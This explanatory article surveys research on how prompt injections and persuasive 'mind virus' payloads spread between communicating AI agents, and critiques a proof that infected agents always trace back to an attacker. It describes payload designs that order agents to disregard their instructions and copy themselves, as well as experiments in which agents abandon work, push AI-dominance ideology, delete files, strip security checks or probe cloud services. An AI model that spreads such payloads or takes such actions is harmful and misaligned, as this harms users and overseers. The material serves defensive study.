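# How compromise spreads between AI agents that exchange messages, and when it can be traced back to an attacker

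## Agents, communication graphs and what counts as compromise

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and exchange messages as they work. Each agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and it acts over several steps instead of answering once. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists four traits of an agent: it takes in input from its surroundings, keeps a state from one turn to the next, makes and carries out plans, and changes things outside itself by using tools or writing to other agents.

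If an outsider gets control of one agent, its messages may compromise the agents that read them, and those agents may spread the compromise through their own messages. Security researchers usually study this spread by drawing the system as a graph, with arrows between agents, and asking which agents an attacker could reach. Whether following the arrows backwards from an agent that has gone wrong leads to an attacker depends a good deal on what the arrows represent and what "gone wrong" means. A common assumption is that it always does.

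### Why agents read each other's output

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. A lead agent receives the user's question, makes a plan and starts several subagents. Each subagent searches the web for its part of the question and sends back a summary of what it found. When the lead agent has enough information, it passes the findings to a citation agent, which matches the statements in the finished text to their sources.

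Developers use several agents mostly because together they can get through more material than one. When a language model produces its next output, it can only work with the text in its context window, which has a limited size, and each agent has its own window. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a lead agent with subagents did 90.2 percent better than a single agent, but multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat.

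The lead agent saves effort only if it relies on the summaries without reading every web page behind them. It therefore takes in material from pages it never opened, chosen and reworded by agents it has no particular reason to doubt. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) notes more generally that agents collaborate by exchanging messages, delegating tasks and sharing context, and that malicious text travels by the same routes, usually unfiltered.

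### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which an outsider's instruction overrides what the user or developer asked a language model to do. In the direct form, the attacker writes the instruction into the model's input. In the indirect form, the attacker plants it in an email, a PDF or a web page that an agent later opens during a legitimate task. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's brochure that contains an instruction to recommend a certain website. The injection has worked if the agent adds the recommendation. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) attributes the fault to the application, which treats instructions inside external content as if they had authority over its behaviour.

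Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Both attacks exploit the confusion of data with instructions. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an expert at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating them alike, and thought that defenders may never fully get rid of prompt injection and should work on limiting the damage. A programmer can mark part of a database query as data so that the database never executes it, but language models have no equally dependable marking. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explains that the model cannot reliably tell the developer's prompt from other input.

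An agent's inputs include messages from its peers. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive system instructions, user requests, tool results and messages from other agents in a single context window. All of this text influences what the model writes next, regardless of its source. An agent with no web access can therefore still be exposed to malicious web content, because it may well read a message from an agent that has opened it.

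### The communication graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows between some of them. In a communication graph, the nodes are agents, and an arrow from A to B means that B reads what A sends. Engineers often use arrows to show other things, such as which agent gives orders to which. A diagram of that kind would have one arrow from a lead agent to its subagent, but a communication graph has an arrow in each direction, because the subagent reads the order and the lead agent reads the reply.

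In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) draw an arrow from agent j to agent i if j's output goes into the context from which i produces its next output. The layout of a system may not show what enters each agent's context. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) arranged agents in a line and compared local messaging, where an agent sees only part of the history, from the agents just before it, with global messaging, where it sees everything that came earlier. With five agents, the graph has four arrows if each agent reads only the one just before it and ten if each reads all those before it, though an engineer might draw the same line of boxes for both.

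An agent's in-neighbours are the agents it reads directly. A hop is one step along an arrow. If a route of one or more hops leads from A to B, B is reachable from A, A is upstream of B, and B is downstream of A. A cycle is a route that returns to where it started.

The same information can be written as a table of zeros and ones, the adjacency matrix M, with a 1 in row i and column j when i reads j. The entry in row i and column j of Mᵏ, the kth power of M, is the number of k-hop routes from j to i. B is reachable from A exactly when the entry in row B and column A of Mᵏ is above zero for some k.

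A few layouts come up again and again in the experiments:

- In a chain, each agent reads the one before it. Five agents need four arrows, and the last agent can reach nobody.
- In a tree that runs downward from its root, each agent below the root reads exactly one agent above it, and one agent may have several readers.
- In a star, a central agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, which do not talk among themselves. Five agents have eight arrows, and any agent can reach any other in at most two hops.
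- In a complete graph, everyone reads everyone. Five agents have twenty arrows.

Chains and trees of this kind have no cycles, but the two-way star and the complete graph have many, which complicates the order in which agents act. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of work as a sequence in which no agent reads from a later one. Such a sequence exists only if the graph has no cycle. If two agents read each other's messages, one has to go first, using either what its partner sent in the previous round or nothing.

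### Six agents and two questions

One example is a system with six agents, A to F, and seven arrows: A→B, A→C, F→C, B→D, C→D, D→E and E→D. A and F could be agents that search outside sources. B summarises what A found, and C combines the findings of A and F. D writes a report from the work of B and C. E reviews the draft and sends comments to D, so D and E form a cycle.

| Agent | In-neighbours | Other agents it can reach | Other agents that could have reached it |
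|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | B, C, D, E | none |
| B | A | D, E | A |
| C | A, F | D, E | A, F |
| D | B, C, E | E | A, B, C, E, F |
| E | D | D | A, B, C, D, F |
| F | none | C, D, E | none |

If the attacker is at A, it can reach B, C, D and E. F is safe because no arrow leads into it. Two three-hop routes lead from A to E, one through B and one through C.

Now suppose an investigator knows only that E has gone wrong. The possible origins upstream are A, B, C, D and F, which are all the other agents. F is included, even though an attacker at A could not have reached it, because the attacker might have started at F and reached E through C and D. Knowing which agents A can reach therefore doesn't tell the investigator which agents could have reached E. Working out which agents an attacker can reach also requires knowing where the attacker is, which is what the investigator is trying to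 find out.

How far the graph narrows down the source of a compromise depends on which agent is compromised. B has only one upstream agent, A, whereas the graph rules out no agent as the source for E. If B is also found to be compromised, and there was only one attacker, the possible sources for E narrow to A and B.

Either way, the graph shows only how compromise could spread. E is reachable from A even if B and C ignore every planted instruction they read.

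### What "compromised" has meant

Papers on this subject report infection rates, and the thing they count differs from one paper to the next.

Under one definition, an agent is compromised if it follows the planted instruction. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this compliance from exposure, which begins at the first step where the injected text is in the agent's context. An exposed agent may never comply. The experimenters rebuild the agent's context at that step, run the agent from there many times, and record whether it complies at any later point in each run. Lee and Tiwari also look for compliance, but they judge the outcome of the whole system. A planned data theft counts as a success only if several agents with different tools each do their part.

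Compromise can also mean repetition. To calibrate their model of spread, Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword unrelated to the task and marked an agent as infected once its output contained that exact codeword. This measure is unambiguous and easy to apply, but it counts an agent that copies the codeword while still doing its own job correctly, and it misses one that changes a single character. The same paper has a stricter definition for false claims, which requires adoption "rather than a surface repetition". The agent's output must imply the claim or contain a conclusion that would not hold without it.

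Zhou and colleagues judge compromise by output quality, counting the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, this means the share that give a wrong answer. Language models also get such questions wrong on their own, so a wrong answer is evidence of infection only if the agent had the right answer before it read the other agents' messages.

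Compromise can also mean a change to stored files. Many agents keep memory or configuration files that they read again in later sessions, known as persistent state. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how text influenced by an attacker, once stored in such a file, can be fed back to the model at a scheduled time with no further action by the attacker. Such a compromise lasts longer than one bad reply. Zhang and colleagues require more than an altered file, and count an agent as infected only if the payload (the content that changes its behaviour) is in its core configuration file, runs when a new session starts, and is sent to other agents.

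Zhang and colleagues reported these stages separately. With the language model Kimi-K2.5, the payload got into the configuration file in 65 percent of trials, ran in 48 percent, and was sent to others in 55 percent. All three happened in 40 percent. The infection rate for the same trials is therefore 65, 55, 48 or 40 percent, depending on how infection is defined. The figures also imply that in about 15 percent of trials the agent passed the payload on without running it. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. In general, a carrier is any agent, file or document that passes on harmful content, whether or not it acts on that content.

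An agent can also carry out an attacker's instruction without repeating it. In one of the attacks that Lee and Tiwari built, the last agent in the line follows the instruction but leaves its text out of the reply, so that the user notices nothing. A test for copied text would therefore miss the only agent that does the harm.

A result that holds under one definition of compromise may not hold under another. In the six-agent system, suppose A sends out a planted instruction to recommend a website. B drops it, C quotes it in its summary but doesn't recommend the site, D quotes it and recommends the site, and E has not yet read anything. If an agent counts as infected when it copies the instruction, C and D are both infected, and each reads from a compromised agent. If an agent counts as infected only when it obeys the instruction, D is the only infected agent, and none of the three agents it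 reads is compromised. The messages are the same in both cases, but the rule that an infected agent always has a compromised in-neighbour holds in this episode only under the first definition.

Like rules about spread, rates of spread measured under one definition of compromise may not hold under another. In the calibration by Xie and colleagues, the codeword reached all the agents in a five-agent star within five rounds. When they inserted a bare false claim into two existing software frameworks with a star layout, it got into the final product in at most 12 percent of cases. The set-ups differ in more than the definition of compromise, so the gap can't be attributed to the definition alone. It is still a good reason not to use the spread of a harmless codeword to predict damage.

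The "attack success rate" that most of these papers lead with has the same problem, and papers also calculate it differently. Zhou and colleagues use it for a share of agents, while Lee and Tiwari use it for a share of runs. If one agent in five goes wrong in every run, the first method gives 20 percent. The second gives 100 percent if that agent delivers the final answer, and 0 percent if it doesn't.

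### Attacker agents and infected agents

Compromised agents come in two kinds. An attacker agent is one that an outside adversary controls or has altered directly. An infected agent is one that the adversary did not attack directly but that now does what the adversary wants because of messages it received from other agents. An agent that is neither is clean. If A is the attacker agent and messages have led B and D to do what the adversary wants, then B and D are infected and all three agents are compromised.

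Zhou and colleagues criticize earlier work for not clearly distinguishing the agents where an attack began from those it later converted. Some detectors looked only for the first group. Others scored every agent on a single measure, such as whether its answer was correct, and could not tell the two groups apart. The distinction matters because B and D may still be passing the payload around after an operator disconnects A.

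The distinction between attacker agents and infected agents is least clear at the point of entry. Suppose an honestly built search agent, A, opens a poisoned web page. Nobody has lasting control of A, and no other agent compromised it. Zhou and colleagues count agents as attackers if the adversary has manipulated their inputs, memory or tools, which would make A the attacker agent. Someone who sees A as the first victim would call it infected instead, but then there is no attacker agent upstream of it.

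## How one compromised agent infects another

Suppose agent A in the six-agent system has opened a poisoned web page, and the attacker's instruction is now in its context. C reads A's findings next. For C to become infected and then expose D, up to five things have to happen:

1. A sends C a message that contains the payload. This fails if A leaves the payload out of its summary or refuses to pass it on.
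2. The payload enters C's context. A filter may remove it first, or C may never open the message.
3. C's behaviour changes. C may instead recognise an attack, treat the payload as material to summarise, or try to follow it and get it wrong.
4. C saves the payload in a memory or configuration file. This matters only if the software clears C's context before C next writes to D.
5. C sends D something that can infect D. C may have reworded the payload so much that it no longer works, or may simply not mention it.

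A carrier is an agent that repeats a malicious instruction to other agents, and it keeps the spread going even if it never follows the instruction itself. If an agent follows the instruction but doesn't repeat it, the spread stops along that route, no matter how much harm the agent does.

Whether an infection spreads can depend on how agents store and recall memories. In one experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs and remembered their conversations. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time. The software chose them by how recent, relevant and important they were, and the language model scored their importance. When the payload also got the model to score it as important, the infection reached every agent. Without that addition, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero, presumably because agents stopped recalling the payload.

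### Four kinds of transmission

The most direct payload combines an instruction with an order to copy the whole text into the next message. An agent that obeys produces a new copy of the payload, which therefore self-replicates much as a computer worm does. This works only if the wording survives from one message to the next. Because the instruction is visible in the message, a filter or a cautious model can also detect it.

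An agent can also persuade another that a false answer is right or that a goal is worth pursuing. The bare false claims that Xie and colleagues planted work this way if the receiving agent adopts them. The receiver then argues for the claim or goal in its own words, so persuasion survives rewording, but the content can drift. This can also happen without anyone planning it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) deals with misalignment that agents pick up from one another as they interact.

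A covert bias passes from one agent to another through messages that contain no request for the biased behaviour and no mention of it, so a filter for malicious instructions or a wary receiving agent has nothing obvious to detect.

In delegation, an agent passes a harmful request down to another agent as ordinary work. If a lead agent asks a database agent for customer records, the database agent may hand them over because answering such requests is its job. The database agent then counts as infected, but its goals haven't changed and it may handle the next request normally. The harmful request goes no further if the receiving agent lacks the necessary tool, or if a check finds that the request doesn't fit what the user asked for.

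### Prompt Infection

Lee and Tiwari's 2024 attack, Prompt Infection, used a payload that instructed each agent to copy the entire payload to the next. It also contained an instruction to disregard the agent's original instructions, and it assigned tasks by role, so that an agent with database access fetched records and an agent that could write code sent them to the attacker. The payload included a shared note where each agent could add what it had found.

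The comparison payload did not include the instruction to copy itself. It directed the first agent to output a certain command, which the second agent then received as a command. Nothing in the payload would make the second agent pass it on to a third.

They tested self-replicating and non-replicating versions on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, pairing 120 user requests with three kinds of attack (scams, manipulated content and malware), and tested data theft separately. When every agent saw the full message history, the self-replicating version of those three attacks had a success rate 13.92 percent higher than the non-replicating version with GPT-4o and 209 percent higher with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, self-replicating attacks succeeded about 20 percent less often than with the full history, because a single agent that didn't cooperate could stop the attack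 from spreading. The non-replicating version struggled to compromise more than two agents.

For data theft with the full history visible, self-replication still helped when there were three agents, but with more agents the non-replicating attack did better by 8.48 percent on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to each agent having to copy the payload accurately as well as do its share of the theft. Copying seems to be worthwhile mainly when the payload cannot otherwise reach the agents needed for the attack.

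These attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o, the stronger model, than against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lee and Tiwari sorted the failed attacks by cause and found that GPT-4o had ignored the planted text in 66 percent of failed self-replicating attacks, against 9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo failed, it was more often because the model did nothing, made an error or garbled the copy. They conclude that GPT-4o is better at recognising an attack but more dangerous once compromised. The claim about danger follows from the results, but the claim about recognition is less certain, because the share of failed attacks that a model ignored doesn't show how often it ignores attacks overall.

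### Bias without an instruction

Work on covert bias grew out of subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait not mentioned in the training data. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked whether a bias could spread through messages without any training.

The researchers first looked for numbers that sway a model. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on every three-digit number from 000 to 999. Each time, they used the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) to tell it to favour that number. Some numbers made the model much more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite. With 613, for example, it leaned towards lions. Researchers don't fully understand why such links exist.

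The main experiment used six agents in a chain. The first had instructions to favour the number and to spread its love of that number, and the other five had an ordinary system prompt. After the conversation, Weckbecker and colleagues asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They discarded conversations in which any agent had named the target animal, which made up less than 1 percent of the total.

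Talking about any number changed the answers, so the useful comparison is with random numbers. The first agent named the lion 65.6 times as often after a conversation about the strongest of ten selected numbers as after one about a random number. The ratio was 24.7 for the second agent and 6.3 for the sixth. Averaged over all ten selected numbers, the ratio fell from 20.2 at the first agent to 2.1 at the sixth. The lion showed one of the stronger effects among ten animals, and the effect was still statistically significant for six of them at the fourth agent and for three at the last.

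There is much less evidence of harm. Weckbecker and colleagues also picked numbers that made the model more or less accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, and ran a chain of three agents. The last agent answered 73.8 percent correctly after a conversation about a "deceitful" number and 74.2 percent after one about a "truthful" number, a statistically significant but tiny difference. The same model got 78.7 percent with a neutral prompt and no conversation, so the conversation lowered accuracy by between four and five points with either kind of number.

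The messages could have looked odd to an operator, who would have seen agents enthusing about a number. The link between number and animal also differs from model to model, so in a system that mixes models, an agent could repeat the number without acquiring the bias itself and still pass the bias on to others.

### Mind viruses in a coding team

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL studied open persuasion between agents. They define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads an agent holding it to pass it on.

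In the first set-up, six agents worked on a shared software project. They took tasks from a queue, wrote files in a common workspace, sent each other private messages and each kept a memory file. One of the six was the attacker. Its system prompt gave it an ideology and a drive to spread it, and it could only send messages. The experimenters used another model, Kimi K2.5, to rewrite the most successful prompts over about nine generations. The results therefore show what a patient attacker can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how often ideas would spread on their own.

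Two of the ideologies were fairly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were not (world dominance for one country, and AI dominance over humans). At the end of a run, the software sent each agent a message that its context was about to disappear and gave it a last chance to write down what mattered. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file then clearly advocated the ideology.

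The harmless ideologies spread among agents on nearly every model. AI dominance spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The experimenters had developed the harmful payloads on Gemini 3 Flash after every attempt on Claude Haiku 4.5 failed, which is good evidence of Haiku's resistance. The evidence for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 is weaker because they faced payloads made for a different model.

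Infected agents abandoned their assigned work. In the whale runs, the attacker agent went beyond persuasion and gave a clean agent the job of documenting a network of underwater microphones. That agent then wrote to other clean agents about the project. In the AI-dominance runs with Gemini 3 Flash, agents wrote scripts that would restore the ideology to files, and they often discussed isolating or "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined. Plainly dangerous actions were rare, but in one trial out of twenty, an agent sent commands to probe the cloud provider's internal services.

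In one variant, the attacker agent could write to only one colleague, who could write to everyone else. Adoption was low because the ideology mostly failed to spread from that colleague to the rest of the team.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second set-up tested longer routes. Two agents met, had ten turns each to act and exchange messages, and then lost their context, keeping only their files. If the new agent was infected, it then met another new one.

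Each agent had a memory file and a file named SOUL.md, which held its personality and goals. The software inserted SOUL.md into the system prompt at the start of every session. Papadopoulos and colleagues took this arrangement from OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. They used four payloads that called for an action, ranging from leaving a cryptocurrency advert in a text file to deleting the user's files. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained the payload's message and were likely to make the agent spread that message when it next ran.

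They also recorded whether a failed hop was the sender's doing or the receiver's:

| Sender | Receiver infected | Sender did not pass it on | Receiver did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, with the payload planted in SOUL.md | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent with the payload in SOUL.md | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent with the payload in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Of the agents infected along the way, 88 percent had the payload in SOUL.md and the rest had it elsewhere. The payload worked poorly in other files because agents often overlooked or dismissed it when it wasn't in their system prompt at startup.

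Later hops were lost because senders never tried to spread the payload. Receivers further down the chain were no harder to convince. Later agents with the payload in SOUL.md succeeded in 71 percent of their attempts to spread it (55 of 77 per hundred cases), compared with 62 percent for the first agent (61 of 99).

Distraction was one reason. When the experimenters gave agents coding tasks, infection rates fell, mostly because an infected agent found its old project files when it woke and resumed work on them. Agents with a blank SOUL.md and nothing to do were the most susceptible. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages and lowered the infection rate considerably.

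The choice of model mattered at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune: even the first agent, which had the payload in its own SOUL.md, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as resistant, though less so with a blank SOUL.md. GPT-5.4 had been immune to the AI dominance payload in the coding team but was roughly as susceptible to the action payloads as Claude Haiku 4.5, so resistance to one payload evidently doesn't reliably predict resistance to another.

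### One paragraph of warning

The simplest and most effective defence that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested was a paragraph added to SOUL.md. It warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas. It also said that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a sign of such an idea and should be refused. With that paragraph in place, none of the four action payloads spread, and some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to delete the payload.

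A defence that works against existing attacks may fail against attacks designed to beat it, so the experimenters repeated their evolutionary search with warned agents as the target. The model rewriting the payloads had access to the full transcripts, which showed why each attempt had failed. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, no payload had spread beyond one hop. They report only one that could make a single hop, and it did so about 5 percent of the time.

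They offer a plausible reason. A payload without an instruction to pass it on dies out because agents forget to spread it, and adding that instruction makes it exactly what the warning describes. This is encouraging, but the search covered only Claude Haiku 4.5 and used one method of generating payloads, and they acknowledge that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to drop its safety rules) might make an agent ignore the warning. The argument also doesn't extend to covert bias. In the six-agent chain of Weckbecker and colleagues, the later agents had no instruction to spread anything, so a warning about such instructions might not be triggered. A broad warning might also lead agents to refuse honest requests, since agents that delegate work routinely ask one another to do things and pass them on.

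### Self-replicating injections at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an automated attacker had come up with self-replication during testing. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the attacker, a language model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI rewarded it when an attack worked, and rewarded other models for resisting and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of test scenarios, while human testers found one in 13 percent.

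GPT-Red produced prompt injections that got an agent to carry out a harmful task and copy the injection somewhere another agent might read it (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The copies went into emails, files and code comments. In one case, an agent deleted a folder of reports before writing the injection to a file. In another, an agent removed a security check from a build script. The email and file cases used research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a longer attack through Slack used GPT-5.5. OpenAI published the finding on 25 September under the title *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*.

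An injection may need only a simple instruction to spread by email. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, describes a user who asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a workout. The email contained a rule that replies must quote the original in full. The assistant complied, so its reply contained the injection too. People often quote emails in full, so the copying would look normal to anyone checking the outgoing message.

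OpenAI ran all of these tests with simulated tools and saw no effects outside the tests. In its examples, one agent reproduced the injection, but no second agent read that copy and reproduced it again. The examples show that an agent can be made to send the payload on, but they don't measure how often the next agent would be infected.

OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red to train future models against self-replication. Such training has worked well against ordinary injections. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. The self-replicating examples were indirect, arriving in emails and files, so that figure may not apply to them.

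### From one hop to many

Even if an attack usually spreads from one agent to the next, it may rarely reach the end of a short chain. Suppose each agent has a 60 percent chance of infecting the next, regardless of what happened earlier. The infection then has a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of surviving two hops, 22 percent for three, 13 percent for four, and about 8 percent (0.6⁵) for five.

An attacker has difficulty spreading an infection along a chain of agents because there is only one route. If each infected agent meets several others, the infection can grow even though most routes fail. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rough condition for growth, which is that each infected agent must meet more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection per meeting. If p is 60 percent, each infected agent must meet more than about 1.7 others.

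The calculation also assumes that hops are independent, but they usually aren't, partly because agents in a system often run on the same model. If a payload infects the first agent, we should expect the next one to be susceptible too. Suppose half of all systems use a model that a payload infects 90 percent of the time, and half use one that it infects 30 percent of the time. The average for the first hop is still 60 percent. But the payload survives five hops in 59 percent of the first group and 0.2 percent of the second, an average of about 30 percent, which is almost four times the 8 percent above.

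Hops also depend on one another because the payload changes along the way. When Papadopoulos and colleagues sent ideologies down chains of up to ten hops, many kept spreading after losing their content. A payload about American dominance ended up as a remark that the agents relied on ordinary Linux computers. One about AI rights ended up as only a practice of treating the next agent's mind as real. Agents reworded what they received into something more palatable, and it blended with the helpful personality already in their SOUL.md. In these runs the infection rate held steady while the ideology faded, so counting infected agents would not have shown that the attacker's aim was gone.

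The payloads that kept their content best included an instruction to copy them word for word. All four action payloads had this instruction, and all four were still spreading after 20 hops. However, the experimenters ran 20 meetings at each hop, divided among the infected agents, so the experiment continued as long as one of the 20 succeeded. If half of all meetings lead to infection, all 20 meetings in a hop would fail about one time in a million. A chain with only one meeting per hop would survive 20 hops just as rarely. The experiment therefore shows that the payloads stayed infectious, but not that one planted copy would usually get that far. The experimenters also deleted every file except SOUL.md between hops, which forced the payload into the file where it spreads best.

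Some of the payloads changed over the 20 hops, and a few of the changed versions infected new agents more often than the originals. In effect, the chain selected for these versions, because only payloads that spread reached the next hop. One successful change added a list of the agents that had carried the payload so far, which would help an investigator if it was accurate.

In more crowded surroundings, infection mostly stopped after one hop. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where an infected agent had to write a post that would infect whoever read it. Some payloads infected the first reader, but none infected a second, even when the payload was harmless. The first reader's own post mixed the payload with philosophical musings like those on the rest of the site, leaving too little of it to infect the next reader. The researchers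 had partial success only when the payload installed a script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, so the agent didn't have to copy the text faithfully. With Gemini 3 Flash, this method spread the infection one hop about 60 percent of the time.

They also searched posts from the real Moltbook up to March 2026 and found about 2,000 that looked like attempts to start something self-spreading. The most prominent was an invitation for agents to post in a particular forum and repeat it in everything they wrote afterward. A few independent agents did so, but seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic, and the forum went quiet soon after those accounts stopped.

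## The claim that every infected agent traces back to an attacker

If harmful content passes between agents by message, it seems that tracing the messages back from an infected agent should eventually lead to an attacker. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues stated this intuition as a formal property and published a proof in the paper that introduced INFA-Guard, a system for detecting attackers and infected agents. The property would let a defender use the communication graph as evidence. If an agent looked infected but no agent upstream looked suspicious, either the alarm would be false or the defender would have missed an attacker or another infected agent upstream.

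The property holds under assumptions that the published proof leaves out, and it can fail without them. The six-agent system with arrows A→B, A→C, F→C, B→D, C→D, D→E and E→D can show where it fails.

### Who counts as infected

Agents work in rounds, numbered from 0. A judging function, J, returns 0 for an agent's answer if the attack succeeded and 1 if it didn't. Under Definition 3.1 of INFA-Guard, an agent v belongs to the infected set for round k if:

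- v is not an attacker agent,
- J is 1 for v's answer in round 0, and
- J is 0 for v's answer in round k.

An agent counts as infected overall if it meets these conditions in at least one round.

Zhou and colleagues describe an infected agent as one whose internal logic the attack has compromised or misled. Their formal conditions are looser. They compare two answers from the same agent and don't involve messages, arrows or any influence from the attacker. In the experiments with poisoned memories, J was a language model that compared each answer with the correct one, so any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. In those experiments, an agent therefore counts as infected if it starts out right and ends up wrong, for whatever reason.

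The comparison with round 0 also means that an agent that is wrong at the start can never count as infected, even if it later drops its own mistake and argues for the attacker's answer. And the definition works only if agents give their round-0 answers before reading one another. Under Zhou and colleagues' general rule for a round, an agent reads what its in-neighbours have just written in that round. If agents followed this rule in round 0 too, an attacker at A could lead B to a wrong answer before B had given any answer of its own, and B would never count as infected.

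### Property A.1 and its proof

Property A.1 contains a statement about paths and a statement about probabilities that depends on it. According to the first, every infected agent v has a compromised in-neighbour u, and a path leads from v through u to an attacker. Zhou and colleagues write paths from reader to sender, against the arrows, so the attacker is upstream of v. They add that every agent on a path of harmful information is infected except the attacker at its end, and that the compromised agents therefore divide into trees.

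The proof is one short paragraph, which comes down to four steps:

1. Suppose the statement fails for an infected agent v. Then all of v's in-neighbours are benign, which contradicts v's being infected.
2. So v has a compromised in-neighbour u. If u is an attacker, the proof is finished.
3. If u is infected, treat u as v was treated. It has a compromised in-neighbour u₂, on a path from u to an attacker. Putting v at the front gives a path from v to an attacker.
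4. If u₂ is an attacker, the proof is finished. Otherwise, repeat.

Step 1 is a contradiction only if benign agents can't make another agent go wrong and nothing except an in-neighbour can. Definition 3.1 includes neither condition. A smaller error is that the statement could also fail for v when v has compromised in-neighbours but none of them traces back to an attacker. So step 1 shows at most that v has a compromised in-neighbour.

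Step 2 is fine. Step 3 assumes that u has a path to an attacker, which is the claim being proved, applied to a different agent. A proof by induction can do this, but only if some quantity gets smaller each time, so that the process must end. This proof has no such quantity, so step 4 doesn't show that the repetition ever stops.

If the graph has no cycles and step 1 is right, every infected agent traces back to an attacker. A walk backwards along the arrows from an infected agent can't return to an agent it has already visited, so it ends after a limited number of steps. It can't end at an infected agent, because by step 1 an infected agent always has another compromised in-neighbour to move to, so it ends at an attacker. The rounds that Zhou and colleagues describe are possible only without cycles, so under their description the induction works if step 1 is right. But any system in which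 a reviewer sends comments back to a writer has a cycle.

### Two agents that vouch for each other

Suppose that there is no attacker, and that D and E, which read each other's messages, are infected while the other four agents are clean. D and E each have the other as a compromised in-neighbour, so both satisfy step 1. The walk backwards alternates between D and E forever and never reaches an attacker.

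If only compromised agents can infect others, two agents can't each have been infected by the other, since one must have turned first, when the other was still clean. But the proof can't use that fact, because the graph doesn't record when anything happened. The gap has some practical importance because INFA-Guard's detector keeps an agent on its list of infected agents if any neighbour is also on the list, so two neighbouring agents flagged by mistake could keep each other there.

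One remedy is to give each agent a separate node in the graph for each round, as *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. If E uses D's round-1 message when it updates in round 2, an arrow goes from D in round 1 to E in round 2. If E then replies, another arrow goes from E in round 2 to D in round 3. Every arrow points forward in time, so the cycle between D and E becomes a line.

Computer forensics has long had the same problem with provenance graphs, which record reads and writes among programs and files. *vCause* (2026) explains that conventional provenance graphs lack time order and so can't reflect causality accurately. Versioned graphs fix this by adding a new node for a file or program whenever its state changes.

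### An honest mistake that counts as an infection

Step 1 has another gap, which time order doesn't close. Suppose the attacker is at B, and F is an honest agent that has the wrong answer from the start, perhaps because it misread a source. C starts with the right answer, reads F's findings and adopts F's answer. C is then infected under Definition 3.1, because it isn't an attacker, was right in round 0 and is wrong now.

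C reads only A and F, and neither is compromised. A is clean. F is wrong, but it isn't an attacker, and it doesn't count as infected because it was never right. The only attacker, B, can reach D and E but not C.

Debates among honest agents often produce such cases. In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. *SLMJury* (2026) describes debates among three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with no attacker. If all three began with the right answer, they kept it, because agreement ended the debate. If they began by disagreeing, wrong peers swayed the correct agent in 35 to 40 percent of cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 87.81 percent for a single agent to 87.04 percent after debate, but Definition 3.1 applies to individual agents, so each swayed agent would count as infected.

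Telling agents to aim for correct answers doesn't seem to prevent this. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports an experiment in which agents were told that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise it. They didn't switch from right answers to wrong ones significantly less often, and in many cases they switched more often.

### Messages in the wrong order

The arrow from B to D doesn't show when B messages D. Suppose B sends D only one message, before A's first message reaches B. The graph still contains the path A→B→D, but nothing A wrote can have reached D along it.

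An infection can only travel along a time-respecting path, which *Temporal Networks* (Holme and Saramäki, 2011) defines as a sequence of contacts whose times never decrease. The paper takes the term from *Connectivity and Inference Problems for Temporal Networks* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar, 2002). For agents, a slightly stricter definition makes sense, in which each message is sent after the previous one has arrived.

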